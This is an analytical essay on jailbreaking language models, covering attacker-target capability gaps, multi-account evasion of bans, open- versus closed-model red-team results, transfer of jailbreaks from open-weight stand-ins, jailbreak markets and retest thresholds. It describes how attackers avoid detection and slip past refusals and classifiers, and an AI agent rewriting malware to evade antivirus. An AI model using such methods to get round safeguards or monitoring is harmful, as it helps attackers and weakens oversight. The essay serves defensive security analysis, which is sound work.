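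How often a weak attacker succeeds against a much stronger target is uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues report that when the capability gap was below −3.5, meaning that the target was far more capable than the attacker, no success rate exceeded 20%. Their median curve predicts about 0.1% at that gap. But each pairing covered only 50 requests, so one success is a 2% rate, and the experiment can't distinguish a very small risk from none. A provider therefore can't rely on the curve to show that weak attackers will always fail.

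An outsider could make up some of the difference by training an attacker specifically for the target model. But Panfilov and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and early 2025, in which attackers trained on one target often did poorly against newer ones. The outsider would then have to keep retraining the attacker, and training requires sending the closed model many messages.

### What the provider can see

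A provider often can't tell from a single message whether the sender is an attacker or an ordinary user. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the open ports on a network. Security teams use it to find ports they should close, while attackers use it to find a way in. Most people who ask a model about such tools are developers, students or defenders. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic has Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

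A series of messages reveals more than a single message, but only if the provider can tell that they came from the same source, which attackers try to prevent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China that spread their traffic across multiple accounts, using software to register accounts automatically or to pool accounts at several AI companies behind one relay.

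Extra accounts improve an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example of a ban after three flags, the attacker had about a 9.5% chance of succeeding before it lost its account. By the formula for repeated attempts, ten accounts raise that to 63%, and 25 accounts, which would cost $100 at $4 each, raise it to 92%. This assumes that the company never connects the accounts and that the request isn't one the model always refuses. Google says that providers can use network data to detect traffic from these relays, so the first assumption may fail, but it gives no figure for how often.

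Providers close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The totals cover every sort of violation, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer its service, so they don't show how many of these users were trying to jailbreak a model. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more users, better detection or more automatic registration.

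The provider can also change or withdraw the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), the company said that the US government had ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals. It has since redeployed the model worldwide with a new classifier against the jailbreak that prompted the order. An update can't take back answers that an attacker has already received, but it can prevent later ones. A developer can't update or withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

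Schneier (2026), a security expert, treats the episode as a plain failure of a restriction meant to make the model safe in his blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Anthropic replied to the order by pointing out that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Both can be right, because a method that works on a few tasks bypasses the safeguards without being a universal jailbreak.

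Anthropic has since drafted a scale for such disputes, which rates jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it. A scale like this treats security as a matter of degree, which is more useful for thinking about a closed model than asking whether anyone has ever broken it. But the model in question was Anthropic's own, and others may disagree with the draft's thresholds.

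### Open and closed models on the same requests

Scale AI's test allows a direct comparison. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts asked for eight kinds of help a cybercriminal might want and used 20 tactics to get a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the replies and counted one as a violation if it was meant to aid an attack and was specific enough to act on.

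| Model | Prompts that produced a violation |
|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% (about 814) |
| Every closed frontier model | under 16% (at most 295) |
| The two best closed models | under 1% (at most 18) |

For someone with a list of ready-made prompts, the choice of model matters a lot. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the weights, because the companies also trained their models differently, and a test through an interface measures the model together with any filters around it. Hidden weights can't explain why the closed models' rates range from under 1% to something below 16%, so training and filters must matter a great deal. The open-weight model in the first row had the most violations of all six, so it may not be typical of open-weight models.

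The test leaves out most of what an attacking model does. Every prompt was a single message written in advance, so no attacker could read a refusal and try again, or lead the target gradually towards the answer. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless separately. They also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs. A violation rate of under 1% for single messages could be much higher under either condition. The measured rate could also be slightly too high, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would produce about 18 false violations. The prompts also covered only cyberattacks, a subject on which companies set very different limits.

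Contests between human attackers support the same conclusion and also indicate how long it takes to break a model. The testing company Gray Swan opened a public contest in September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that open models from Chinese labs often gave way within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break those too within about a day. Fredrikson says the labs' models have become substantially more robust since. In 2024, keeping a model closed delayed attackers by some hours, which helped the provider only if it was monitoring for attacks.

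Oathout and colleagues argue that a closed model that refuses ordinary security questions protects nobody, because attackers will switch to a more permissive one. This is persuasive for anything an open-weight model can do, but much less so for abilities that only the strongest closed models have, which are the ones their providers most want to protect. The seller who paid $4 for his key seems to have reasoned the same way. He recommended other models for requests that Claude refused, but his product still used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious vulnerabilities and GLM-5, a Chinese model, to write reports.

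### Practising on an open-weight model

An attacker can test messages on an open-weight model run on its own computer, where no provider is watching, as a stand-in for the closed model. It can then send the closed model only the messages that worked, which leaves the provider far less to detect through account monitoring.

Jailbreaks found on small open-weight models have "transferred straight to frontier systems", according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, the notes to a September 2026 interview with Fredrikson. He was one of the four researchers who introduced the token-level search that Chao and colleagues compared with PAIR.

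How well transferred prompts work depends heavily on the target model. Suppose an attacker sends five PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, all for the same request and each with an independent chance of success. Against GPT-4, where the transfer rate is 27%, at least one prompt works 79% of the time. Against Llama 2, where the rate is 1%, at least one works 5% of the time. Both figures are upper limits because real prompts for the same request tend to fail together. Five messages are too few for most monitoring to detect, so GPT-4's provider would have to rely on the model's refusals and on classifiers.

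An attacker can use an open-weight stand-in to find messages that get past a model's refusals, but can't test those messages against the provider's private classifiers. This is another reason to run separate classifiers and keep them private.

Stand-ins for closed models may improve. Angell and colleagues found that training one model on another's harmless answers makes jailbreaks transfer better between them. Companies call this kind of training distillation, and some developers use it to copy a stronger model's abilities without permission. Anthropic's September report includes one such case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. An open-weight model distilled from a closed one would probably also be a better stand-in for it, but nobody seems to have tested this on a current frontier system.

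### Use outside research

There is little public evidence that criminals use one model to talk another out of refusing. Plenty of evidence shows that they jailbreak models, but in the documented cases people appear to do the persuading.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that hackers linked to governments tell Gemini false stories, typically that they are security professionals doing legitimate work. It also describes Android malware that sends Gemini a prompt with a harmless persona to get help operating the victim's phone. The prompt is fixed, and nothing rewrites it after a refusal. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive, automated prompts, but it did so to analyse software flaws and check that its exploits worked, not to get past refusals. Google assessed that during early 2026 attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of frontier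 models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, though its report is otherwise frank about misuse of its own product.

Jailbreaks are also for sale. ZeroFox, a security company, found offers on Telegram for jailbreaks of nearly every major model. It also found a forum user who said that channels and bots sold cheap prompts. It found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although another forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable's restrictions within a day of its release. ZeroFox didn't verify the sellers' claims. A market in ready-made prompts would help explain why few criminals use an attacking model, since buying a working prompt is easier than running a search for one.

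The seller in Mascellino's report, who goes by Trim, is the best-documented case. In March 2026 he posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about getting past Claude's refusals, and by June he was marketing an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, with his jailbreaks built in. He claimed a 90% success rate for one method, which nobody has confirmed. He also said he had based one of the tool's prompts on a leaked copy of Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. Cato Networks, the security company that found him, argues that knowing the exact wording lets an attacker work around each clause instead of guessing. Anthropic doesn't count such leaks as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its system prompts itself. That position is reasonable if trained refusals and classifiers block most harmful requests, because the system prompt reveals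 little about either.

The closest thing to a model-driven attack outside a laboratory is Pliny the Liberator's disputed jailbreak of Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that he used "multi-agent" prompting, and HEAL Security reports that a jailbroken Opus model helped bypass Fable's controls. Neither account establishes how much the helping model contributed, and Pliny publicises his jailbreaks instead of using them for crime.

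Some criminals have the skill to automate such attacks. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. PAIR uses the same cycle of trying, reading the result and revising, but against a language model instead of antivirus software. Apart from the distillation case, none of the report's cases, which run to August 2026, involved misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic's safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been public for less than three months by then, and the report only includes misuse that Anthropic detected.

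All of this evidence depends on what providers can detect. A provider usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a suspicious message, and it can't report a successful attack that it never flagged. The lack of documented cases is therefore decent evidence that model-driven jailbreaking isn't yet a common criminal method, but it doesn't show that nobody does it.

Panfilov and colleagues describe the real-world harm from jailbroken models as rather limited, but they rely on work from 2023 and 2024, when models could do much less. Oathout and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations and the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. A jailbroken agent may do most of the job that a chatbot's answer would leave to the criminal, so a given success rate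 now means more potential harm than it did when PAIR came out.

### Retesting after a new open-weight release

A security test measures a model against the attackers available at the time, so its result can go out of date even if the tested system has not changed. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that when a much stronger open-weight model is released, developers must re-evaluate the systems they have already deployed.

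Their curve gives a rough idea of when. Suppose a developer will tolerate a success rate of *s* within 25 attempts, and its model scores *t* on MMLU-Pro. The attacker's score *a* at which the curve reaches that rate is the solution of

logit(*a*) = logit(*t*) + (logit(*s*) + 0.79)/1.73.

| Tolerated success rate (%) | Attacker's score, target at 0.85 | Attacker's score, target at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
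| 5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A developer with a model at 0.85 and a limit of 10% would want to test again once an open-weight model passed 0.72. Individual targets fall so far from the curve that these scores can suggest when to run a test but can't replace it. A heavily safety-trained model may resist attacks for much longer, as the early Llama models did. A new attack method is also a reason to retest, because it can raise success rates without a new model.

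The retest has to use the new model, with its refusals removed, to attack the whole product. Replaying an older attacker's messages would not show how much better the new model is at attacking. Developers have some advantages over outside attackers because they can test without being banned, know how their safeguards work, and can fix a weakness before an outsider finds it. But they have to repeat the test for every older model that customers still use.

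A stronger open-weight model also makes some jailbreaks matter less. Anthropic's draft scale measures what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, once a free model will answer a question, getting a closed model to answer it adds little. After a major open-weight release, attacks on a developer's model may succeed more often while some of the successes matter less, so the developer should measure both how often attacks succeed and how much they matter.

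Panfilov and colleagues also want developers to test, before releasing a new model, how well it attacks other models. A company that skips this test can still restrict a closed model after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to test beforehand, while it can still decide not to publish the weights.
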